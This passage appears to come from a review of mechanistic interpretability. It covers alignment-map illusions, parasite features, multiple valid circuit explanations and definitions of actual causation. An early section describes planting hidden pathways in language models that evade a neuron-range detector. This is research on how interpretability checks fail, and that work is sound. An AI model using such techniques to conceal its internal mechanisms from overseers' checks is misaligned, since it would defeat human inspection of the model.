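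Liu and Chen's own detector repeats the run while holding every MLP neuron later in the network within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway made individual neurons unusually active, partly because it is designed to suppress this kind of activity. When they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Checking for unusual combinations of neurons helped in some models but not in others.

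They also found that optimised searches tend to settle on these pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways made individual neurons unusually active, DAS was trained on the altered models and between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes came mainly through those pathways. Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and easy to trigger, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is in practice. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task when they kept DAS away from the directions that normally carry the variable. Nobody knows the true mechanism in an unaltered model, so Liu and Chen call these successes candidates.

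### Parasite features

A swap can also make the wrong variable look like the cause without using a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The thought experiment adds one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a map that combines this neuron with the direction for number can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

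In general, a parasite feature needs two directions in a layer with activation vector h. A *discriminative direction* d separates the inputs into two classes, so that d·h is above a threshold δ_d for every input in one class and below −δ_d for every input in the other. A *steering direction* s controls the output. The network gives one kind of output when s·h is above a threshold δ_s and the other kind when s·h is below −δ_s. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses d to move activations along s although d and s are causally unrelated in the network.

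Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist, they are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}$$

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance along s between a natural activation and a steering threshold, ε_max is the largest natural value along s in either direction, and ε_spread is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class. Roughly, the classes must be tight and far apart compared with the distance the activations have to move.

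To see how the construction works, let d and s be perpendicular. The map reads the difference between source and base along d, then writes it along a combination of d and s:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(d\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,(d + \lambda s)$$

The number λ lies between the two sides of the inequality. If the source and base belong to the same class, the difference is at most ε_spread, so the activations move along s by less than ε_gap and don't cross a threshold. If they belong to different classes, the difference is more than 2δ_d, which is enough to move even the most distant activation past the threshold on the other side.

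Suppose a layer has a coordinate g for gender, which is close to 1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones, and a coordinate n for grammatical number. The verb is plural if n is above 1 and singular otherwise. Every test sentence has a singular subject, with n between −0.5 and 0.5. The base is (−1, −0.2), with a masculine subject, and the source is (1, 0.3), with a feminine one. With λ = 1, the swap gives (1, 1.8) and the verb becomes plural.

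The map behind this swap re-codes (g, n) as (g, n − g). When we change the first coordinate and keep the second fixed, n has to change by as much as g. We had the same choice when picking a companion variable for h₁, where keeping u fixed instead of h₂ changed the effect of the same neuron. We introduced the connection between gender and number by holding n − g constant, so the map is not evidence that one already existed.

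Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference between the classes. If d and s are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two passes on only half of the difference along d. Sutter and colleagues therefore require δ_d to exceed ε_max + δ_s, and limit the variation within each class more tightly. The example above fails this condition but would meet it if the gender values were 3 and −3.

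The network must already give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, even when the maps are unrestricted. The three listed assumptions leave this requirement out. A model that uses singular verbs with feminine subjects doesn't implement the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs" under any map. The theorem is therefore most worrying for tasks that the network performs correctly.

### Gender, verbs and carrying one

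In their first experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on this false rule in pythia-1b, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The training data also included pairs of the same gender, for which the swap was supposed to leave the model's preference unchanged. They used rotations and a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the layer and then apply an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of these two coordinates strongly changed the odds of a plural verb on new sentences, and the effect was more consistent across layers than with rotations alone.

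Results in other models show that rotations aren't safe either. In Qwen2-1.5b, the change in log odds at the best layer was 2.83 with the larger class and 2.03 with a rotation. A change of 2.83 multiplies the odds of the requested kind of verb over the other kind by about 17. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation gave a slightly larger change than the larger class, 2.53 against 2.46. There was no reason for either model to have learned the rule.

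The second experiment tested a more plausible rule. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A model might have an internal variable that records whether to carry. If so, giving that variable its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. This variable had been proposed in an interpretability benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, but rotations had failed to locate it. The larger class of maps succeeded, most clearly in layer 20.

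Several results suggest that this success is also parasitic. The model normally gets 99.1 per cent of the sums right, and it still got 98.8 per cent right after Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer gave an average accuracy of 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13. The found subspace may matter slightly more than a random one, but a model that relied on it for carrying should have failed on many more sums. Sutter and colleagues caution that networks can compensate for removed parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that the subspace is unused.

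They also trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. For every number from 1 to 9, the map could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by that number, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. The model is very unlikely to have a separate variable for adding 7 whenever there is a carry. The success for 10 is little evidence of a carry variable, because the same search would have succeeded for almost any number.

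For the remaining evidence, Sutter and colleagues mapped the two-dimensional space by moving prompts to points throughout it and recording how the output changed. In both parasitic cases, the two classes of natural prompts lay side by side in a central region where the output didn't change. The output changed only further out, along a diagonal perpendicular to the one that separated the classes. In a comparison task with true number agreement, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs, and the same direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output.

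The position of the prompts is better evidence than the right angle. An invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions by stretching the space, but it can't move prompts from one output region to another. The comparison also includes only one faithful case, so we don't know how often genuine variables look like this.

"Causally unrelated" is the least exact part of the definition. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which should generally be enough: the two properties are unrelated in the data, or moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary that the steering direction controls. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but carrying and the tens digit don't, because a model that adds correctly has to connect them somehow. The case against the carry feature therefore depends on the experiments.

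Makelov's illusions are a special case in which the network doesn't use the discriminative direction and the steering direction is normally inactive. A parasite feature can also use two directions that are both active and useful, such as one for the subject's gender, which a model needs to choose "he" or "she", and one for its number, which the model uses to choose the verb. The network may even produce the swapped activations often on other inputs, so a check for unusual activity could miss them.

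### Checks and their limits

One useful check is to compare the learned swap with a swap of everything in the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which says how fast the output changes as we move in each direction. To a first approximation, a swap along a unit direction v changes the output by

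$$(w\cdot v)\,(\Delta\cdot v)$$

and the effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping everything. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy network with x = 1 and x = 5, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane of h₁ and h₂ have effects of 4 and −4, and copying the whole plane does nothing.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps improving as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on the last activations before the output in six small language models, using film reviews. Changing the single direction it found shifted the log odds between two answers 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. The DAS direction in GPT-2's residual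 stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream, although Makelov and colleagues have other evidence that this direction is faithful. An excess shows that the measured effect is inflated, but the direction may still carry the right variable.

The same comparison should expose the parasite features. In the example with gender and number, copying both coordinates gives (1, 0.3) and the verb stays singular. The maps of the two-dimensional space suggest the same for the carry feature, since each class of prompts lies in a region where moving a prompt has no effect. Copying all of the model's activations at that point would be less informative, because it would also copy the digits of the other sum.

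The checks cover different errors, and each has gaps:

| Check | Error it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs that separate properties which usually go together | Crediting X₂ with the effect of X₁ | Pairings that nobody thought to separate, or can't separate within the input range |
| Swap the whole component or subspace | A part with an effect that the whole lacks | A false direction in a place that also carries the real signal |
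| Swap only the part that the next weights read | A dormant pathway that depends on the null space | A parasite feature whose discriminative direction has another use |
| Hold later neurons within their normal ranges | A hidden pathway with unusually active neurons | Unusual combinations of neurons that are each within range |
| Train the same kind of map on a rule the network can't be using | A search that would succeed for almost any rule | Whether the sensible rule is false, since both may pass |
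| Remove the subspace and measure performance | A subspace that the network doesn't need | A subspace whose loss the network makes up for elsewhere |

Failing one of these checks is evidence against a particular location and map, but the high-level variable may still exist. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so something in it has to distinguish sums that carry from sums that don't. Sutter and colleagues note that the model could represent the carry variable non-linearly, in which case none of their maps would find it.

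## Checking whether other explanations pass as well

Two rival explanations can both pass all of these checks. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the parameters of a model. Suppose measurements follow y = (a + b)x. From data on x and y, we can learn that a + b is 5, but a could be 2 and b 3, or a could be 10 and b −5. Statisticians say the sum is *identifiable* from these data but a and b are not. More data of the same kind won't determine a and b, so we would need a different experiment, such as one that sets b to 0.

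In interpretability, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets given standards of validity for a given behaviour (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). A claim can be well posed without being identifiable in this sense, because a test can have a definite outcome for the claim and the same outcome for rival explanations.

### Two algorithms for "exclusive or"

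Their main example is a network that computes the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

$$P = A \text{ or } B, \qquad Q = \text{not}\,(A \text{ and } B), \qquad y = P \text{ and } Q$$

Another checks for each input whether it is the only one that is 1:

$$R = A \text{ and not } B, \qquad S = B \text{ and not } A, \qquad y = R \text{ or } S$$

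| A, B | P | Q | R | S | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q each have the same value on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), so a layer that holds only P and Q has lost the information needed to compute R. Likewise, R and S each have the same value on (0, 0) as on (1, 1), so a layer that holds only R and S doesn't determine P.

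Suppose one researcher says that the two neurons in a hidden layer hold P and Q, and another says that they hold R and S. They run the network on the base (0, 0) and copy the first neuron from the source (1, 1). Under the P and Q account, P becomes 1, Q is still 1, and the output should be 1. Under the R and S account, both values are 0 and the output should be 0. These predictions differ, so at least one account is wrong. Across all 16 pairs of base and source, the predictions differ for 6. If the network uses P and Q, the claim that the first neuron holds R therefore has an IIA of 62.5 per cent.

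If two explanations both have an IIA of 100 per cent, their predictions can differ only for experiments outside the test, because both correctly predicted what the network did on every swap we tested them on.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep and which to delete. Méloux and colleagues chose such small networks so that a computer could try every combination.

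They searched in two orders. Starting with the circuit, they kept each subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. Then, layer by layer, they looked for every way to divide each neuron's activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the neurons feeding it. Starting with the algorithm, they took a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps, requiring an IIA of 100 per cent for each step.

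| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| What a candidate has to pass | The circuit works alone, and the gates fit its activations | Every swap of a single intermediate value gives the predicted output |
| Explanations of one XOR network | 85 circuits with 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all | 159 mappings, from only two candidate algorithms |
| Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
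| Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The mappings in the table are "minimal", which is meant to avoid counting the same mapping several times. The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit-first medians are underestimates, because that experiment considered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

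Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because sharing a few neurons among several tasks leaves less room for alternatives. The number fell statistically significantly as gates were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

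In the circuit-first search, an interpretation only has to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. The algorithm-first search tests swaps, and far fewer explanations pass. In one experiment with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 107,000 interpretations on average, while the algorithm-first search found 9.86 mappings, spread over 2.7 algorithms. The searches cover different candidates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the swaps.

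### Which of these explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the explanations they found are incompatible. But many pairs that meet it don't contradict each other.

Their appendix lists every mapping that the algorithm-first search found in another XOR network. Four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, twelve in total. One formula is "not (A and B), and (A or B)", which is our P and Q algorithm. Another, "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", is the same formula with the intermediate values negated, and its two mappings use the same pairs of neurons as the first formula's. The other two formulas have four mappings each, which match up in the same way. If we ignore which value we call 0 and which 1,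 the twelve mappings reduce to six. None of the four formulas uses "A and not B" as a step, so the R and S algorithm isn't among them.

The six remaining mappings all put "A and B" in the same neuron of the first hidden layer. They differ in where they put "A or B" and in whether they use that step twice. Those that use it twice also differ in which neuron of the second hidden layer holds a later step. One mapping puts "A or B" in the first neuron of the first hidden layer, and another puts it in the third. These two claims are compatible if each is only that swapping the neuron has the effect of changing "A or B", but they would conflict if each also ruled out any other neuron playing this part.

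Two readings can also be coarse versions of a more detailed one. In one circuit from this network, a hidden neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. We can read the neuron as "not both" or as "neither", depending on the activation threshold we use to separate 0 from 1. Each reading merges two of the three cases.

Even the P and Q algorithm and the R and S algorithm can both be true of one network. Let the first hidden layer hold P, Q and a copy of A, and let the second layer compute

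$$R = P \text{ and } Q \text{ and } A, \qquad S = P \text{ and } Q \text{ and not } A$$

The output is "R or S". R and S have the values in the table on all four inputs. If we swap P or Q in the first layer, separately or together, the output is always "P and Q", as the first algorithm predicts. If we swap R or S in the second layer, the output is always "R or S", as the second predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent because they describe different layers, and a longer model with all five intermediate values includes both. Neither should be called *the* algorithm of this network, but each makes correct predictions about its own variables.

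Other explanations in the appendix do conflict. Take two of the 24 interpretations of the circuit with the three-level neuron, and call the neurons in its second hidden layer U and V. Under both interpretations, U is 1 when the inputs are equal, and V is 1 unless both inputs are 1. They differ only in the gate for the output:

| A, B | U | V | "not U" | "V and not U" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
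| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two gates give the same output on every input. They would differ if U and V were both 0, which never happens in an ordinary run. An experimenter can create this combination, and test whether V affects the output, with a single swap: running the circuit on (0, 1) but replacing V with its value from (1, 1). If the output gate is "not U", V has no effect and the output stays at 1. If the gate is "V and not U", the output falls to 0.

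Some of the explanations in these large counts therefore come from relabelling, different places or different levels of detail, and others are genuine rivals that the test was too weak to separate. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many there are of each, and we can't work it out from their totals.

### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained on logic gates are very different from language models. They took a step towards realism by training a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three narrow layers, the first and last with three neurons each. They cut the network at the first narrow layer and searched only the small part after the cut, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the part before the cut can be joined to each of these, so if there is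 at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209. This result doesn't establish how many algorithms fit the network.

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that passes the same test as the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each perform indirect object identification with 100 per cent accuracy when everything else is set to zero. After finding the first, they searched for the second with a penalty on reusing the first one's edges. The subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500, and they share only 96. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46.

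This is strong evidence against assuming that only one circuit in GPT-2 can do this task, but weaker evidence about rival algorithms, because two subgraphs with different edges might carry out the same steps. Accuracy here means only that the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. As with flexible alignment maps, an optimiser choosing among 32,500 edges may assemble a working subgraph that doesn't reflect how the complete model normally works.

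Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, instead tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The study used questions that need two steps. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but the model must first identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer. In 28 cases across three small language models, copying all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each had the same effect.

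These alternatives appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was small, and in 4 of 13 where it was large, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. A simple explanation that doesn't involve rival mechanisms is that the neurons' effects nearly add up, so if the lead is small enough, either half of the group can overcome it alone. The question of which subset is *the* cause would then have no single answer.

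Sometimes several explanations pass because the network really has several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), which found that small changes in training can lead to quite different algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". A single network may also run several imperfect copies of them in parallel. A method that always returned one explanation would be wrong about such a network.

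### Is one working explanation enough?

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and find it in the dispute over Makelov's interpretability illusion, where Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its results remain useful for prediction and manipulation. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but give the same predictions.

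This answer is good when the explanations differ only in their labels. It also holds for the two-layer XOR network, where either algorithm could guide an intervention. But if we only want to predict the output on ordinary inputs, all 45,543 interpretations do equally well, and so does a four-row table of inputs and outputs. The answer also doesn't help someone who wants to control the output through V, since one interpretation implies that this will work and the other implies that it won't.

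Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related objection in discussing a proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability research by its success on well-chosen proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal. They argue that success on a proxy is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data.

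Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses need different amounts of detail, so not every application needs a unique explanation. Sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the model's representation only up to a change of coordinates that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering a model may require only finding the subspace that contains a concept, without knowing what each direction in it does. Editing one piece of knowledge may require identifying the individual components.

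### Can stricter standards leave only one?

Another response is to raise the standards until a single explanation remains, for instance by preferring simpler ones, such as circuits with fewer parts. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, and they doubt that it should, since an entirely different account of a network isn't wrong just because it uses one more neuron.

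They see more promise in the fuller requirements of causal abstraction, which include accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving out any component. The conflict over V supports this, because a swap can settle it and the circuit-first standard doesn't include swaps. But stricter tests can't remove harmless alternatives. No experiment can settle whether to call a value "both" or "not both", and in the two-layer network both algorithms pass every relevant swap.

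A third suggestion is to combine several criteria. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2024 framework by Martina Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers build explanations at several levels and test them in different ways. This makes an explanation more trustworthy, but a new criterion eliminates rivals only if some of them fail it. The XOR network has only four ordinary inputs, and every surviving explanation already gets them right.

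Theory can also guarantee a unique answer under some assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives conditions under which we can learn the high-level model from the low-level variables without first proposing an algorithm. It assumes that the low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors, and that every factor has "anchors". These are low-level variables that influence only that factor and others that only that factor influences. We don't need to know which variables are the anchors. If the assumptions hold and the search considers only solutions with anchors, the factors are unique apart from simple changes such as renaming or re-coding their values.

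This condition is demanding. In the XOR algorithms, A and B both feed P and Q, and both feed R and S, so neither input is an anchor for any of the four. In an ordinary network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so anchors could exist only where training has left many weights at or near zero. Saulus and colleagues tested their theory on simulated systems with a known answer. They also applied the method to a network trained on arithmetic, but judged those results only qualitatively.

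### Reporting what the survivors agree on

The remaining option is to report every explanation that the evidence can't separate. A list of 45,543 interpretations would be useless, so we first need to decide when two of them count as the same.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition correctly counts relabelled interpretations as equivalent, since any network that computes "both" in some neuron also computes "not both" in that neuron. It also distinguishes the P and Q algorithm from the R and S algorithm, because a network whose only hidden layer holds P and Q implements only the first. But two interpretations that aren't equivalent can still both be true of the same network, as these two algorithms are of the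 two-layer network.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to specify that interpretation. They change parts of one network that don't matter for the task, which should produce another implementation of the same interpretation. They then check whether the altered network's activations are closer to the original's than to the other network's. If the two networks share an interpretation, the altered network's activations should not be consistently closer to either one's. The score is 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always can.

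Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. Scores averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups and 0.43 within the sorting group. Networks that used the same algorithm scored much higher. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts of each model they could change.

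Explanations that are not equivalent may still give the same answer to our question. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. They call a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart by interacting with the model an *equivalence class*. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value throughout each class, even if we can't tell which member of the class is true.

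In the XOR circuit, if the estimand is the output on (1, 0), it doesn't matter which interpretation is right, because they all give 1. If the estimand is the output when U and V are both 0, the interpretations that fit ordinary runs give different answers, so we need the swap. In a language model, we might copy activations into a layer and find that the model refuses fewer requests. This experiment identifies the average effect of that change on the prompts tested, but not "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the model might have the same effect.

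Researchers don't often state such limits. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section on identification assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers, although the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details. Lin and Liu also examined ten papers more closely, including the main text, and found that six partly discussed such assumptions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and don't regard the findings themselves as unreliable.

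In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show how to combine such a report with a search for better experiments. Their method keeps every candidate that fits the observations, looks for an intervention for which two of them predict different results, carries it out and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention that departs from the observed case by no more than a chosen amount. Several candidates may remain, but if the true one was on the original list, all of their predictions within that limit are correct.

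On this approach, distinguishing many explanations may not take many experiments. An experiment with two possible results can at best halve the list, so distinguishing 910,000 explanations that all make different predictions would take at least 20 such experiments. It could take many more if each experiment rules out only a few explanations. Explanations that make the same predictions don't need to be distinguished.

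Khanzadeh and colleagues tested their method on networks that process images of three coloured digits, in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. A network could therefore use either shape or colour and give the same answers. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was using, and every certificate was correct when the true explanation was among the candidates.

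That condition is the weak point, because nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network. In some of the tests, the network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on. The surviving candidates could then agree with one another and still be wrong about interventions on that unit, and the procedure would not reveal the error. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed errors in 69 per cent of the certificates that covered interventions on a bypassed unit.

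## Stating that a circuit causes a behaviour

A claim that a network implements an algorithm describes the steps of a computation. A circuit claim may specify only where the computation happens, as in "these 26 attention heads cause the model to name the right person". "Cause" can mean several things here, and a circuit can pass the test for one meaning but fail another.

### Four claims in one word

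Given a behaviour and a way of scoring it, let s(K) be the average score when the components in K run normally and the experimenter ablates the rest. If N is the set of all components, s(N) is the intact network's score, and s(∅) is the score with every component ablated.

| Claim about circuit C | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It is sufficient | Ablate everything outside C | s(C) is close to s(N) |
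| It is necessary | Ablate C and nothing else | s(N without C) is close to s(∅) |
| It has no idle parts | Ablate everything outside C, then one part e of C as well | s(C without e) is clearly different from s(C), for every e |
| It was the actual cause on one input | Change C's values on that input, perhaps while holding other components at the values they had | The outcome changes, and changing fewer parts of C would not have changed it |

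The first three claims are about averages over an input range, and the fourth is about a single event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) makes the same distinction between "smoking causes lung cancer" and the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer.

Researchers usually call sufficiency *faithfulness* and the absence of idle parts *minimality*. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues define faithfulness as

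$$f(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(N) - s(\varnothing)}$$

which is 1 if the circuit alone matches the whole network and 0 if it does no better than a network with everything ablated.

### Two neurons that are each enough

Suppose y = max(h₁, h₂), both neurons are 1, and we ablate a neuron by setting it to 0. Ablating either neuron alone leaves y at 1, but ablating both changes it to 0. If y = min(h₁, h₂) instead, ablating either one changes y to 0.

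| Output | Circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | No idle parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(h₁, h₂) | h₁ alone | yes | no | yes |
| max(h₁, h₂) | h₁ and h₂ | yes | yes | no |
| min(h₁, h₂) | h₁ alone | no | yes | no |
| min(h₁, h₂) | h₁ and h₂ | yes | yes | yes |

No circuit in the max network passes all three tests. A circuit that includes both neurons contains one it doesn't need, and a circuit that includes only one leaves out the other, which can replace it. So a published circuit may fail one of these tests because the network is redundant.

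The simplest account of causation is counterfactual dependence, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In the max network, neither h₁ nor h₂ passes the test alone, although the two together do, so a search that ablates one component at a time would miss both neurons. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers rely on counterfactual dependence without allowing for them.

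Ablating every combination of components is infeasible in a real model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations where a component is inactive. On an input where both neurons are 0, setting either h₁ or h₂ to 1 raises y to 1, so this method finds both. It shows that each neuron can produce the output, but not which of them did so when both were active.

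Mueller admits that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their contributions generally add up, so removing any one still has a measurable effect.

### Which neuron was the cause?

Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015. In the modified version, the values x of a set of variables X are an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

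1. X had those values and φ occurred.
2. For some other values x′, and some set W of other variables, φ would not have occurred if we had set X to x′ and held W at the values w that it actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

and if W is empty it is the but-for test.

Holding W fixed matters in cases of *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No fact we can hold fixed makes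 Billy's throw a cause.

Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each neuron in the max network is a cause, because we can set h₂ to 0 first and then observe that changing h₁ changes the output. Under the modified version we can't do this, since h₂ was actually 1, so only the pair is a cause and each neuron is *part* of a cause. Halpern's example is a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started.

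He also shows that adding variables for how the fire started can turn each part into a full cause. A real network supplies such variables, because it has to compute the maximum somehow. Here are three ways to do it with ReLU units:

| How the network computes max(h₁, h₂) | Actual cause of y = 1 when both neurons are 1 |
|---|---|
| r = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), y = h₂ + r | h₂ |
| r = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), y = h₁ + r | h₁ |
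| p = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), q = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), y = (h₁ + h₂ + p + q)/2 | h₁, and separately h₂ |

In the first network, r is 0. If we set h₂ to 0 and hold r at 0, y falls to 0, so h₂ is a cause. Setting h₁ to 0 changes nothing, whatever we hold fixed. If we don't hold r fixed, setting h₂ to 0 raises r to 1 and y stays at 1, so h₁ is a backup that makes up any shortfall in h₂. In the third network, setting h₁ to 0 while holding q at 0 gives y = ½, as does setting h₂ to 0 while holding p at 0.

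All three networks give the same output for every setting of h₁ and h₂, so ablating only those two neurons cannot distinguish the networks. To say which neuron caused the output, we need to include the later units in the network graph.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and others continue to propose alternatives. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) builds a definition on sufficiency instead. If parts of causes count as causes, this definition gives a different answer from Halpern's modified version in only one of the paper's examples, and Halpern agrees that his version gets that one wrong. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists refinements as recent as 2025. A claim about what caused a particular output should therefore name the definition it uses.

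### Dependence that stops halfway

In a circuit, a can affect b and b can affect the output without a affecting the output, so following the arrows in a circuit diagram can mislead us. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

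With a for the boulder, b for ducking and y for survival, we can write this as

$$b = a, \qquad y = \min(1,\; 1 - a + b)$$

When a is 1, b and y are also 1. If we then set b to 0, y becomes 0. If we instead set a to 0, b becomes 0 but y stays at 1.

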